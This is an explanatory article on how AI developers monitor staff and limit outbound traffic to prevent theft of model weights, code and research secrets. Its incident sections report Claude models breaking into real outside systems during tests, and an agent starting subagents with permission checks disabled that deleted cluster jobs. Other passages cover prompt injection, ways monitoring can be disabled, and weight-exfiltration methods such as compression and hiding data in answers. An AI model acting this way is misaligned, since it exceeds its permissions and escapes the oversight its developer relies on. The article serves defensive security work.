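# Monitoring employees at AI developers to prevent the theft of model weights, code and secrets

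## What employee monitoring at an AI developer is meant to catch

Employee monitoring at an AI developer means recording and reviewing what staff do on company systems to detect anyone taking the company's models, code or research. AI developers are companies that train large AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their engineers and researchers need access to valuable material to do their work, and anyone with that access could misuse it. Security specialists call anyone with such access an insider, whether employee or contractor. Exfiltration is their term for moving data out of an organization's control without permission.

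Most of the tools for monitoring employees at AI developers come from other industries, though the material they have to protect is more unusual. For example, many of the monitoring measures in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the security around the company's Claude models, are standard practice elsewhere.

### What there is to take

Most attention goes to model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards or retrain it to remove its safety training, and the developer cannot recall a stolen copy. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) noted that developers keep weights mostly in data centers but that some copies are still on researchers' laptops.

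Weights are also very large. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) puts them at several terabytes. For example, a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which would take about four and a half hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. A thief therefore needs time, and a developer can increase that time by limiting outgoing traffic.

Source code takes up far less space than model weights. The programs that train and run a large model may fit on a memory stick, and engineers download parts of them every working day. Documents are often smaller still. Thiergart cited a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design, which would generate very little traffic compared with one copy of a model's weights.

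Research ideas are probably the hardest of these things to guard. Thiergart said an algorithmic secret, such as a method that makes training cheaper or a model better, can be "just a couple lines of code". A two-kilobyte message describing it is a billion times smaller than a two-terabyte set of weights, and a researcher can also memorize the idea and send nothing. The loss may still be serious, because a rival who learns the method can speed up its own research. Thiergart added that knowing a company's secrets helps anyone who wants to sabotage its work. Anthropic (2026) still has non-binding security plans from October 2024 on the web page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety rules. Under these plans, only certain roles should have access to assets such as training techniques and hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before a training run.

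Thieves steal credentials, such as passwords, keys and tokens, to gain access to the systems they protect. A security blogger's digest of Anthropic's second risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes one case. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which the company was holding back from general release. That model remained accessible to them for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so it was unaware of the problem for nearly all of that time. The contractors did not gain access to any model weights.

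People often discuss plans for products and training runs before writing them down. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room, according to SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), and OpenAI dismissed the engineer. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* adds that the device was allegedly placed inside toilet paper behind a television in a room for executives to capture confidential talk about the company's technology. A hidden microphone may leave no trace in records of files opened or data sent. An older remedy is to search for such devices, and Anthropic's 2024 plans provided for regular sweeps of its premises with detection equipment.

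### Who might take it, and why theft looks like work

Four kinds of people can cause a loss. A careless insider means no harm but might paste company code into an outside service to fix a bug, or email a document home to finish it over the weekend. A malicious insider takes material on purpose, perhaps for money, a new employer or a foreign government. A coerced insider acts under pressure from someone else, and Anthropic includes the coercion of employees among the physical attacks in its threat model. The fourth is an outsider who has stolen an employee's account, for instance through a fake login page, so that the company's records show the activity under the employee's name. An unusual download could come from any of the four, and the right response might be a reminder of the rules, a dismissal, help for a frightened employee or new credentials, depending on who was behind it.

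An outsider who breaks into a network tends to leave signs, such as failed logins, unfamiliar software or a connection from a strange address. An insider may leave none of these. When a researcher copies a model's weights from one cluster of machines to another, the logs may show the same command, account and hour whether the researcher is running a test or collecting the weights for a buyer, because logs don't record what someone intends to do next.

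In its February report, Anthropic names ten notable measures for protecting weights. Four of them serve mainly to establish that a real employee is using a real company machine: hardware security keys, approved devices, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, and a rule that sensitive requests must come from approved network locations. A dishonest employee can pass all four checks without faking anything. Some of the other measures address insiders more directly. A second employee must approve requests for access to weights, the network limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, and automated software searches the combined logs for anomalies.

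A second approver helps only if that person examines the request carefully, and people who spend their days approving harmless requests may stop doing so. Anthropic saw a similar problem with its coding agent, Claude Code, which usually asks employees to approve commands they have not already allowed. The company judged this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because nearly every command employees see is harmless. A colleague's request for weights may well get more attention than a program's command, but an employee who plans to steal the weights can usually give a legitimate work reason for the request.

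### From a recorded event to a decision

Monitoring involves several steps between an employee's activity and a decision about it. Knowing which step each tool belongs to makes the tools' names easier to understand. Suppose an engineer uploads an archive of training code to a personal cloud account at 11 p.m.

The laptop, the code server and the company's network equipment can each log part of what happened, such as the account, file, time, number of bytes and destination. Logs alone don't stop a theft or alert anyone, but an investigator will have little evidence without them. Anthropic's 2024 plans include sending the major security logs to one central platform, called a SIEM (security information and event management), where staff can search the logs and write rules that check them automatically.

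Data loss prevention software, or DLP, inspects the content being transferred. If an engineer uploads an archive of company code, DLP may recognize it and, depending on its settings, log the upload, warn the engineer or block the transfer. An egress control restricts traffic leaving the network and need not identify the content. It may forbid traffic to personal cloud accounts or cap the speed of all outgoing traffic. Behavioral analytics, which vendors sell under the name UEBA, compares the engineer's activity with the same person's past activity and with that of colleagues in similar jobs. If the engineer normally downloads from two code repositories a week but downloads from thirty in one night, the software produces a high score. DLP and egress controls can interrupt an upload in progress, but a behavioral score can help stop one only if the company connects it to another control or a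 person acts on it.

Some detection rules don't require statistics. Anthropic planned to plant decoys on its systems, including fake model weights. Security specialists call a planted file or credential a honeytoken. Nobody has a legitimate reason to touch one, so a single attempt to open it is enough to justify an analyst's review.

A DLP match, a high score or access to a decoy raises an alert, which starts a review. Under Anthropic's plans, playbooks (set procedures for each type of alert) automate part of the investigation, and analysts then manage the incident as a case. In the example, an analyst would want to know whether a manager had approved the upload, whether the engineer had just resigned, and whether someone else was using the engineer's account. The analyst may then close the case, speak to the engineer, suspend the account or bring in lawyers and the police. Most people who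 work late and move large files are doing legitimate work, so a developer has to expect many false alarms.

By May 2025 Anthropic had reported that it was using central logging, automated alerts and decoys, and that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related jobs. It also said that two-party approval makes access to weights easier to monitor. That is plausible, because permission expires after a limited period and each request states a reason that an analyst can check against what the person then did. The company did not give a detection rate for any of these measures.

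### Which insiders the published protections cover

Anthropic classifies insiders by their access to systems that process model weights, not by their skill. A basic insider has neither persistent nor time-limited access to these systems. A sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request time-limited access. A gifted hacker in the sales department who has no access and can't request it is therefore a basic insider.

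The distinction matters because AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the set of protections Anthropic applies to its more capable models, covers only basic insiders. An earlier version of the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", a small group working for a foreign government. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. That same month, it put ASL-3 into effect for the first time with the release of Claude Opus 4. The company called the wider exclusion a minor revision. That description is hard to accept when it comes to staff stealing weights, because the exclusion includes the people with the most direct access to them.

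Anthropic still guards against these people by requiring any employee who needs access to weights to get a second person's approval. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, its announcement of the new measures, it also committed to keep improving its defenses against more sophisticated insiders. But it does not claim that the defenses would stop them, and in February 2026 it wrote that doing so would take security investments beyond what it had achieved so far. The blogger's digest of the August report describes the same exclusion and Anthropic's view that no leading AI developer currently meets the higher bar.

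The digest also gives a reason to expect more attempts at theft. Anthropic has been closing off other ways to get at a model's abilities, for example by verifying customers more strictly and making it harder for rivals to train their own models on Claude's output. Each of these steps makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry than the one it says it meets. The recommendation is in version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). As the commentator thezvi summarizes it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the standard is that theft of weights should not significantly raise the risk of catastrophic harm, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access.

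The usual scale for such standards has five security levels and comes from RAND, an American research institute. In Thiergart's summary, a developer at SL1 can stop amateurs, one at SL3 can handle cybercrime syndicates or insider threats, and one at SL5 can withstand a state that has made it a priority target. SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 belong to separate scales, and Thiergart's short description of SL3 has no exemption for staff who can reach the weights. An earlier commentary, thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Anthropic named SL4 in its recommendations to the industry and wanted protection against insiders to extend up to the chief executive.

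Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people who want American developers to have the option of SL5. Thiergart thinks a developer at that level would have to treat its own AI models as potential insiders too, but that the strict compartments government programs use to contain human insiders would reduce an AI company's productivity too much. Developers do not publish their levels. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most of the leading ones were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, the level where protection against insiders begins.

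## Deciding what to log and keeping the records trustworthy

Investigators can only examine events that a company recorded, so the company has to decide what to log before a theft. A practical way to decide is to imagine specific thefts and work out which records each would leave. Copying model weights leaves different traces from emailing a design document home, and no single log source covers both well.

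AI developers publish little about what they log. Most of the log sources are familiar from other industries, but the activity of AI coding agents is a new one.

### What each source shows and what it misses

The most detailed record of a person's work usually comes from the endpoint, the laptop or workstation they use. Security software on the machine can log each program that starts, with the account, the time, the exact command and the files it wrote, as well as the serial number of any USB drive. If an engineer packs a repository into an encrypted archive and copies it to a memory stick, the endpoint may hold the only evidence, because nothing crosses the network. The software can't detect a personal phone pointed at the screen. It also records little when the engineer uses the laptop only to send commands to a remote cluster, so the cluster's servers need their own logging. Anthropic's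 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists wider logging on the company's machines, which it calls host-level observability, among the results of a security drive that began in April 2026.

Sign-in records come from the service that checks passwords and security keys. Each entry lists the account, time, device, network address and application. These records are most useful for exposing a stolen account, for example when someone signs in from an unknown laptop abroad an hour after the account's owner used it in San Francisco. They don't show what anyone did after signing in. An outsider who steals a session token, the piece of data that keeps a browser logged in, may not generate a new sign-in.

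For model weights, the cloud storage log is probably the most important source, because a thief usually has to read the files from storage. Each entry records the account, the file, the time and the operation, such as reading, copying or sharing. The log also covers copies that the company's own network equipment can't detect, because a thief with the right permissions can have the cloud provider copy files directly into another customer's storage without the data crossing the company's network. The large providers have generally left logging of individual reads off by default, partly because it produces so many entries. A company that keeps the default settings might therefore record who changed the permissions on a set of weights but not who read them. Storage logs also miss copies made from elsewhere, such as a server's memory or a researcher's laptop.

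Network equipment produces flow records, which give the two addresses, the start and end times and the number of bytes for each flow, but not the content. A full set of weights going to an unfamiliar address would stand out, but a short message describing a training method would look like ordinary traffic. Encryption hides the content from most network equipment, and an upload to an employee's personal storage account may go to the same addresses as one to the company's account with the same provider.

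A code host's log shows which account downloaded which repository, when and from what address, so it would show a sudden jump in an engineer's downloads. It doesn't record what happens to the code once it is on the engineer's laptop. GitHub, the most widely used code host, has kept records of downloads made with the standard Git tool for only seven days, so a customer that wants them for longer has to copy them elsewhere.

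Chat and email systems can log only the sender, recipients, time and attachment names, or they can also keep the full text. The shorter record is enough to show that someone sent a design document to a personal address. To find a research secret paraphrased in two sentences, a company needs the full text and a person or language model able to recognize the secret. Neither record covers conversations on personal phones or in person.

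Door readers log a badge number, a door, a time and whether the lock opened. These entries are most useful when combined with other logs. If an account is in use at an office desk but its owner's badge hasn't opened a door that day, someone else may be using the account. Badge records might also narrow down who could have planted a recorder in a conference room, if the room had its own reader. But colleagues hold doors open for each other, many offices don't log exits, and badge records don't show what a person carried out.

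AI coding agents, programs that write and run code on an employee's instructions, can leave unusually revealing records. A full session log contains the instructions, the model's replies, every command the agent ran and any permission the employee granted. If an employee asks an agent to gather the training code and pack it for transfer, the session log records the request, which a file or network log would not capture. The session log exists only if the employee runs the agent through a system that the company records. Agents can also start other agents, called subagents, which the company has to log as well.

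### Making the records trustworthy

In the earlier example, an engineer uploads training code to a personal cloud account at 11 p.m. The code server records thirty downloads at 10:40, the laptop records a new archive at 10:52, and the network records the upload. An analyst can easily follow that sequence. But if the laptop's clock is ten minutes fast, the archive seems to date from 11:02, after the upload began, and the engineer can argue that the upload contained something else.

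Companies keep log times consistent across machines by having every machine set its clock from the same time servers and by recording all times in one time zone. An engineer who controls a laptop may still be able to change its clock, so the system that collects the log entries should also record when each one arrives.

Central collection also protects entries from deletion. If the laptop sends each entry to a separate system within seconds, an engineer who later wipes the laptop destroys only the local copy. While the laptop is offline, new entries are stored only on the laptop, and the engineer could delete them before they are sent.

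A central log still needs protection from anyone who can edit it. Hash chaining makes edits detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and even a one-letter change to the text produces a completely different fingerprint. In a chained log, the computer calculates each fingerprint from the new entry together with the previous fingerprint. If H is the hash function and e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the entries, then:

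h₁ = H(e₁)
h₂ = H(h₁, e₂)
h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)

The table below applies this to the engineer's upload. The four-character fingerprints are invented for illustration; real ones are often 64 characters long.

| Entry | Original text | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes "code.zip" to "photos.zip" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:40, account downloads 30 repositories | a91f | a91f |
| 2 | 10:52, laptop creates code.zip | 3c07 | 70d2 |
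| 3 | 11:00, laptop uploads 4 GB to personal account | e58b | 19be |

Changing the second entry alters its fingerprint and the third entry's fingerprint, even though the third entry itself is unchanged. Deleting the second entry also breaks the chain, because the third fingerprint no longer matches its inputs.

Someone with full control of the log could edit an entry and recalculate every fingerprint from that point on, or remove the last entry and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. To detect this, the company can send the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to a separate system every minute or so. An auditor can then compare the log with those records. The chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged, or an entry that was false from the start.

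Anthropic applies a related check to its models' output. According to *Previous goals*, its archive of completed or changed safety goals, the company now digitally signs all internal token traffic, the text fragments that its models process, so that the recipient can detect any alteration. The checks have found one fault, which was rare and harmless. Anthropic built the system to help verify which weights produced an output, not to protect records about staff, but it suggests that integrity checks are practical even on a very large volume of data.

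Write-once storage blocks edits and deletions until a set date, rather than revealing them afterwards. US securities regulators long required brokers to keep electronic records this way. Some products let an administrator with enough privileges lift the lock, so they don't protect the log if that administrator is the suspect. A password that a program logs by accident also stays there until the date passes.

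How long a company keeps its records limits how far back an investigation can go. Suppose an employee takes five documents a week for six months, about 130 in all. A log that covers only the past 30 days would show about 21 of them, few enough to look like ordinary work. Anthropic is moving toward 30-day retention of customer traffic on its most capable models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security blogger's digest. The company says it caught several attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Thirty days may be enough for that purpose, but an employee can spread a theft over much longer. Sign-ins and reads of weights produce little data compared with network traffic, so a company can keep those records for years.

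An incident at Anthropic shows why old records are worth keeping. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts. The company came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 90 days, it would have lost the evidence of that incident by early May.

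The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious. The first search had missed the evidence because the company overlooked some of its own records. A developer therefore needs an up-to-date inventory of its logs. The commentator thezvi criticizes Anthropic more harshly, for having the transcripts all along but not noticing the break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

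### Noticing when a source goes silent

A log that has stopped receiving entries can look much like the log of a quiet day. To tell them apart, a company can have each source send a short message, called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals, and can set an alarm for when one fails to arrive. This works well for servers, which run all the time. But employees close their laptops every evening, so an alarm for every missed laptop heartbeat would be useless. A better rule for laptops is to alert an analyst when sign-in records show a laptop in use but its security software is sending nothing.

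Heartbeats don't catch every failure, because a system can keep running after it has stopped recording what matters. Anthropic had a failure like this, though it involved misuse of its models rather than theft. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months for contractors whom outside vendors had hired to give feedback on the models. The digest *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging of anything they would have flagged. Staff checking this traffic for flags would have found none and could easily have concluded that there was no misuse.

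If a program had sent a daily test message that the filters should flag, a missing flag would have exposed the fault within a day. A security team can test theft monitoring in the same way, by regularly copying a harmless marked file to a USB drive or a personal account and checking that the expected entry reaches the central log.

Anthropic could reconstruct part of what it had missed because it had kept transcripts of the conversations separately from the flags. It ran another classifier over the transcripts it still had. Excluding the company's own tests, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

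### When an AI agent uses an employee's account

Most logs record which account took an action, and the reader has to assume that the account's owner was responsible. Coding agents make that assumption less reliable, because they often run on an employee's machine with the employee's permissions. If a log shows that an engineer's account copied a folder of weights, the engineer may have typed the command or told an agent to run it. The agent may also have chosen the command itself while working on another task, or followed instructions that an outsider hid in a file or web page, an attack called prompt injection.

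A company that ignores these possibilities may accuse an innocent engineer or let a guilty engineer blame the agent. The problem is growing as agents gain access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. By April 2026, Anthropic had also concluded that traditional access controls and monitoring were no longer adequate for its use of autonomous agents.

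Giving each agent its own identity makes the records clearer. When an employee starts an agent, a central service issues it a temporary credential and records who started it and for what task. If the agent starts a subagent, the subagent gets its own credential, linked to the first. An entry might read "agent 214, started by agent 209, working for this engineer". OAuth, a common standard for giving programs access to services, allows a credential to name both the person and the program acting for them. Separate identities also let the company give an agent fewer permissions than the engineer has, and cut off a misbehaving agent without locking the engineer out.

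Separate identities show which program acted, but not whether an engineer told it to steal, so an investigator also needs the agent's instructions and session log. Engineers can also get around the system by letting an agent use their personal password or a key saved on their laptop. To prevent this, the company could require a person to touch a physical security key for the most sensitive actions. It could also log which program launched each command.

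### The agent that deleted jobs on a sensitive cluster

Anthropic disclosed that it could not establish why one of its agents caused damage. According to the digest *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an employee gave the agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging this employee's AI use or including it in its automated review of agent activity. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led the agent to start subagents with their permission checks turned off. These subagents were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs queued or running on the cluster.

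People discovered the deletion because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. The company could evidently trace the deletion to an agent, so a separate identity would have done little to show what the agent was trying to do, which is the main question, but a session log might have shown it.

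The same lack of logging would be more worrying in a case of theft. Somebody is likely to notice deleted jobs because they disrupt other people's work, but copying weights leaves the originals in place. If an unlogged agent had copied files instead, the company might have had no complaint and no record of the copying.

Anthropic has since added controls that it says would very likely have stopped the agent from bypassing its permission checks. But at the time of the August report, its automated review still didn't cover all employees or all activity on sensitive clusters, and there were simple ways to disable the monitoring. On August 31, Anthropic said it had extended the review to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Those controls would address a mistake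 like this one, but an employee who deliberately avoids monitoring is harder to guard against.

### Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety and security goals, includes a broader one called "eyes on everything". The company wants comprehensive, centralized records of all its critical AI development activities. It plans to have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behavior by human and AI insiders. The purposes include preventing theft and sabotage and checking that nobody has manipulated a model's training.

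The target date is January 1, 2027. On October 19, 2026, the roadmap still listed the goal as open, and its updates included progress on several other goals but nothing on this one. Anthropic says its goals may change, and it had already moved the deadline for part of another security project from May to September.

Anthropic has left some details out of its public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, but shares the full version with all full-time employees. This access lets staff check whether the company is keeping its promises, but it probably also gives dishonest employees a better idea than outsiders have of where the protections are weak.

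## Limiting and watching how model weights leave

Logs can show who copied model weights, but the copy may have left the company before anyone reads the logs, so developers also restrict outbound traffic from the systems that store weights. This is more practical for weights than for most secrets because the files are very large and the servers that run a finished model do a narrow range of work.

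Anthropic has outlined its restrictions, and most public information about OpenAI's comes from the press. The measured results come from researchers' tests on openly available models, which are probably much smaller than the ones these companies sell.

### Closing the environment step by step

Suppose a developer runs a model on a cluster of servers that answers customers' requests. The security team first lists every outgoing flow, meaning any stream of data from the cluster to a system outside it. The servers send answers to customers, logs to the central log platform, performance figures to a dashboard and requests for software updates. An update request carries a little data out even though its purpose is to bring data in.

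Making this list can be useful in itself. Anthropic said in its May 2025 report that it had to work out how data was leaving its internal systems to build its bandwidth controls, and that this also helped it detect and respond to attacks.

The team then sets the network to refuse every outgoing connection unless a rule allows it, a policy called deny by default. Blocking only a list of forbidden sites is weaker, because a thief can use any site that isn't on the list.

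Each rule should name its destination down to the storage account, because a rule that allows a whole cloud storage service also allows employees' personal accounts there.

Next, the team caps the speed of each flow. *SNAS* (2026) describes one way to do this for isolated programs on the data platform Snowflake. The software gives each packet, a small chunk of data, the earliest time it may leave. At a cap of 10 megabits per second, a 1,500-byte packet delays the next one by 1.2 milliseconds. Snowflake sets the cap separately for each machine.

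A flow capped at 10 megabits per second can still carry 108 gigabytes in 24 hours. If the dashboard normally receives 2 gigabytes a day, the team should cap the daily total as well. The figures in this table are invented to show what a finished set of rules might look like.

| Outgoing flow | Allowed destination | Normal traffic per day | Cap per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to customers | Customer gateway | 400 GB | 500 GB |
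| Logs | Central log platform | 60 GB | 80 GB |
| Performance figures | Monitoring dashboard | 2 GB | 3 GB |
| Update requests | Internal software store | 0.1 GB | 0.2 GB |

The team also sets an alarm between the normal level and the cap, so that an analyst can investigate unusual traffic before it reaches the limit. Unusual traffic is easier to spot on servers that run a model than on office laptops, because the servers do one job and their traffic has a consistent format. But customer demand rises and falls sharply, and a surge could trigger the alarm or hide a theft.

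The last step is to stop the transfer, which has to happen automatically on a fast connection because a person may not respond in time. Cutting off the whole cluster would also cut off its customers, so the team would usually want to block a single server, account or destination first.

Some large transfers are legitimate. When a developer releases a new model, it has to copy the weights to other data centers. It can allow this by creating a temporary exception, specifying the sender, recipient, size and end time, and having a second employee approve it. Exceptions that nobody closes leave gaps in security. In May 2025, Anthropic listed reducing the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the work it still had to do.

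### How long it takes to move a terabyte

The time a transfer takes is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at one gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second. It takes 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second and 93 days at one megabit per second. A one-megabyte document takes eight seconds even at the slowest of these speeds, so a rate cap does little to protect small secrets.

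A thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, note that companies already run models at two-fold or even four-fold compression to save money. They examined how much further a thief could compress the weights, since a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training.

| Speed of connection | Uncompressed (1 TB) | 4-fold compression | 16-fold | 160-fold |
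|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 8 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days | 14 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 5.8 days | 14 hours |

The evidence for the last two columns is uneven. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter. After repair training, it scored 54.9 percent on a general knowledge test, down from 56.5. They call this 16-fold compression, though it is nearer 14-fold if the original used the standard 16 bits per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters and much less repair training did worse, falling from 70.5 percent to 61.2 at about seven-fold compression.

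The 160-fold figure comes from a model with 70 billion parameters. The compressed weights stayed close to the originals, but the researchers lacked the resources to test fully whether the model still worked. A developer planning its caps should probably assume that a thief can manage 16-fold compression and treat 160-fold as possible.

Slowing a theft helps only if someone is likely to notice it. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which the defender has a fixed chance, p, of detecting the theft each day, so a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. They assume a p of 0.1 percent because a thief would try to stay inconspicuous. At that rate, a theft lasting 93 days would succeed 91 percent of the time. If p were 5 percent, the same theft would succeed less than 1 percent of the time, but using compression to shorten it to 5.8 days would raise that to 74 percent. A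 developer therefore needs both good detection and a low cap.

### Why the cap has to cover everything

A low cap on each machine or flow can still allow a high total transfer rate. If a developer caps each of 1,000 servers at 10 megabits per second, the servers can together send 10 gigabits per second. At that rate, they could move a one-terabyte file in about 13 minutes if each server sent a different part.

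The rules in the invented table have a similar weakness, because the four caps together allow about 121 gigabytes a day more than normal traffic uses. Someone who could misuse all four flows might move a terabyte in a little over eight days without exceeding any cap, or in about half a day if they compressed it 16-fold.

Daily caps also reset every morning. A thief who takes 5 gigabytes a day would have a terabyte after 200 days, so the company should keep a running total over months too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, a thief cannot have taken more than that, even by a method the security team has never thought of.

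The guarantee applies only to data that passes through the cap. It doesn't cover a drive that a thief carries out of the building, or data that the cloud provider copies directly into another customer's storage. The developer needs separate controls for both.

A developer can also prepare for a theft that succeeds. Brown and colleagues tested hiding a mark in a copy of the weights to record when and where the developer made it. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second for one layer of a model, and the full mark survived a round of further training. If a stolen model turned up later, investigators could use the mark to identify which data center it came from and so which employees to look at first. The researchers didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove the mark. They also tried training a model to make its weights harder to compress, but this raised the compressed size by only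 3 to 10 percent.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

Anthropic announced its bandwidth controls in May 2025, among more than 100 security controls. It called the bandwidth controls preliminary and said they were more specific to protecting weights than the others. When Anthropic detects unusual bandwidth use, its systems can block the suspicious traffic. The company expected to lower the bandwidth limits over time until it was very difficult to steal weights before being detected, even for an attacker who had already broken into much of its network.

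By February 2026 Anthropic had dropped the word "preliminary". It said that the controls make large thefts slower and easier to detect, but did not say that it had reached the goal it set in 2025. Bandwidth controls come first in its list of ten notable protections for weights. The last column of the table below, which is not Anthropic's, describes what each control would leave open to an employee who already has approved access.

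| Control | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth controls | Limit how fast data leaves sensitive environments | A slow transfer that nobody notices |
| Two-party access control | Requires a second employee to approve access to weights | A request with a plausible work reason |
| Software allowlist | Lets only approved programs run on employees' devices | Misuse of an approved program |
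| Hardware security keys | Protect sign-ins from fake login pages | Sign-in with the employee's own key |
| Device authorization | Keeps unapproved devices out of systems with weights | Use of the employee's work laptop |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter | Routes that don't use cloud storage |
| Hourly re-authentication | Shortens the time a stolen privileged session is useful | Signing in again |
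| Network segmentation | Separates systems by sensitivity | Work inside the sensitive part |
| Central monitoring | Searches combined logs for anomalies | Theft that resembles normal work |
| Network source rules | Reject sensitive requests from unapproved locations | Requests from an approved location |

The storage restrictions may matter as much as the bandwidth controls in stopping theft by an employee with access, because the restrictions apply inside the cloud provider's systems and can block a direct copy to another customer's account.

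Anthropic also has to protect weights that run in other companies' data centers, because it sells Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It requires these partners to have equivalent security, and its 2025 report lists examples including audit logs, protections against insiders and approval for access. The list doesn't mention bandwidth caps, though it isn't exhaustive and partners may have them. A cap that covered only Anthropic's own environments would not cover the copies of the weights in partners' data centers.

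Anthropic is now building its own data centers. An October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* added goals for their physical security, with a target date of July 1, 2027. The company is also preparing to run some models on isolated networks, a stricter measure that it had earlier doubted was feasible within one to two years.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted a similar deny-by-default policy, under which its systems could not connect to the internet without explicit approval. This would block connections to unapproved destinations, but the company would still need to cap how much data could be sent to approved ones.

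Neither company has published its limits, how it totals transfers across machines and months, or how quickly it can stop a transfer. Neither has published the results of a test in which someone tried to move a large file out. A thief could use the exact limits to plan a transfer slow enough to avoid an alarm, so there is good reason to keep them secret. Publishing test results would carry less risk, such as the share of simulated thefts a company stopped and how much data got out before it stopped them. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether stealing a model would take hours or months.

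### Reducing the traffic that has to leave

A developer can't block a model's answers, because customers pay for them. It can try to shrink this traffic, which allows a lower cap on outgoing data. It can also require every outgoing answer to match an incoming request, so that a server can't send data out without first receiving a request.

Text takes up very little data compared with images or speech. Brown and colleagues estimate that a typical user who reads ten pages of text a day receives 240,000 bits. If the user also receives an image and half an hour of speech, the total is about 1,000 times larger. They suggest running the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and speech. The servers with the language model's weights then only need to send text, so the developer can cap their output at a level suited to text.

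Compression helps defenders because text is usually easier to compress than weights. In tests on logged conversations, Rinberg and colleagues used a language model to compress answers to about 18 percent of their original size without losing any information, and to 9 percent when they adapted the model to the conversation's topic. If every answer left the data center compressed this way, the developer could set a much lower cap on outgoing data and still serve the same number of customers.

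They also tested a more extreme arrangement, in which the strongest model never sends text. A smaller model outside the protected environment writes an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. The strong model replies with ten bits, and the small model revises its answer. The researchers tested this on problems that the small model, Claude Haiku, had failed and a stronger Claude model could solve. Haiku then solved between 23 and 72 percent of them on easier tests and between 7 and 38 percent on harder ones.

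Much of that improvement may have come from giving Haiku more time to think. On a test of school mathematics, Haiku recovered 19 percent of the problems when it answered its own questions and 23 percent when the stronger model, Claude Opus, answered them. On a set of algebra problems, Haiku did slightly better without Opus. The method is therefore far from replacing normal answers, though it shows how little data might need to leave in some cases.

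### Checking the answers that leave

Anyone who controls the server that runs a model could hide stolen data inside answers that look normal. The data would leave through an approved flow and stay under the cap. Inference verification is a defense against this. It checks whether an answer is the one the model should have produced. ("Inference" is the industry's word for running a finished model.)

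The check is possible because the random choices used to write a model's answer can be repeated. For each token in the answer, the model calculates a probability for every option, and a program picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. In principle, the same model, prompt and seed produce the same answer.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks a model's answers for signs of weight theft. A gateway logs each prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server takes a random sample of the logged answers and uses a trusted copy of the model to work out which token the seed should have selected at each position. If an answer differs too much from the expected tokens, the security team investigates.

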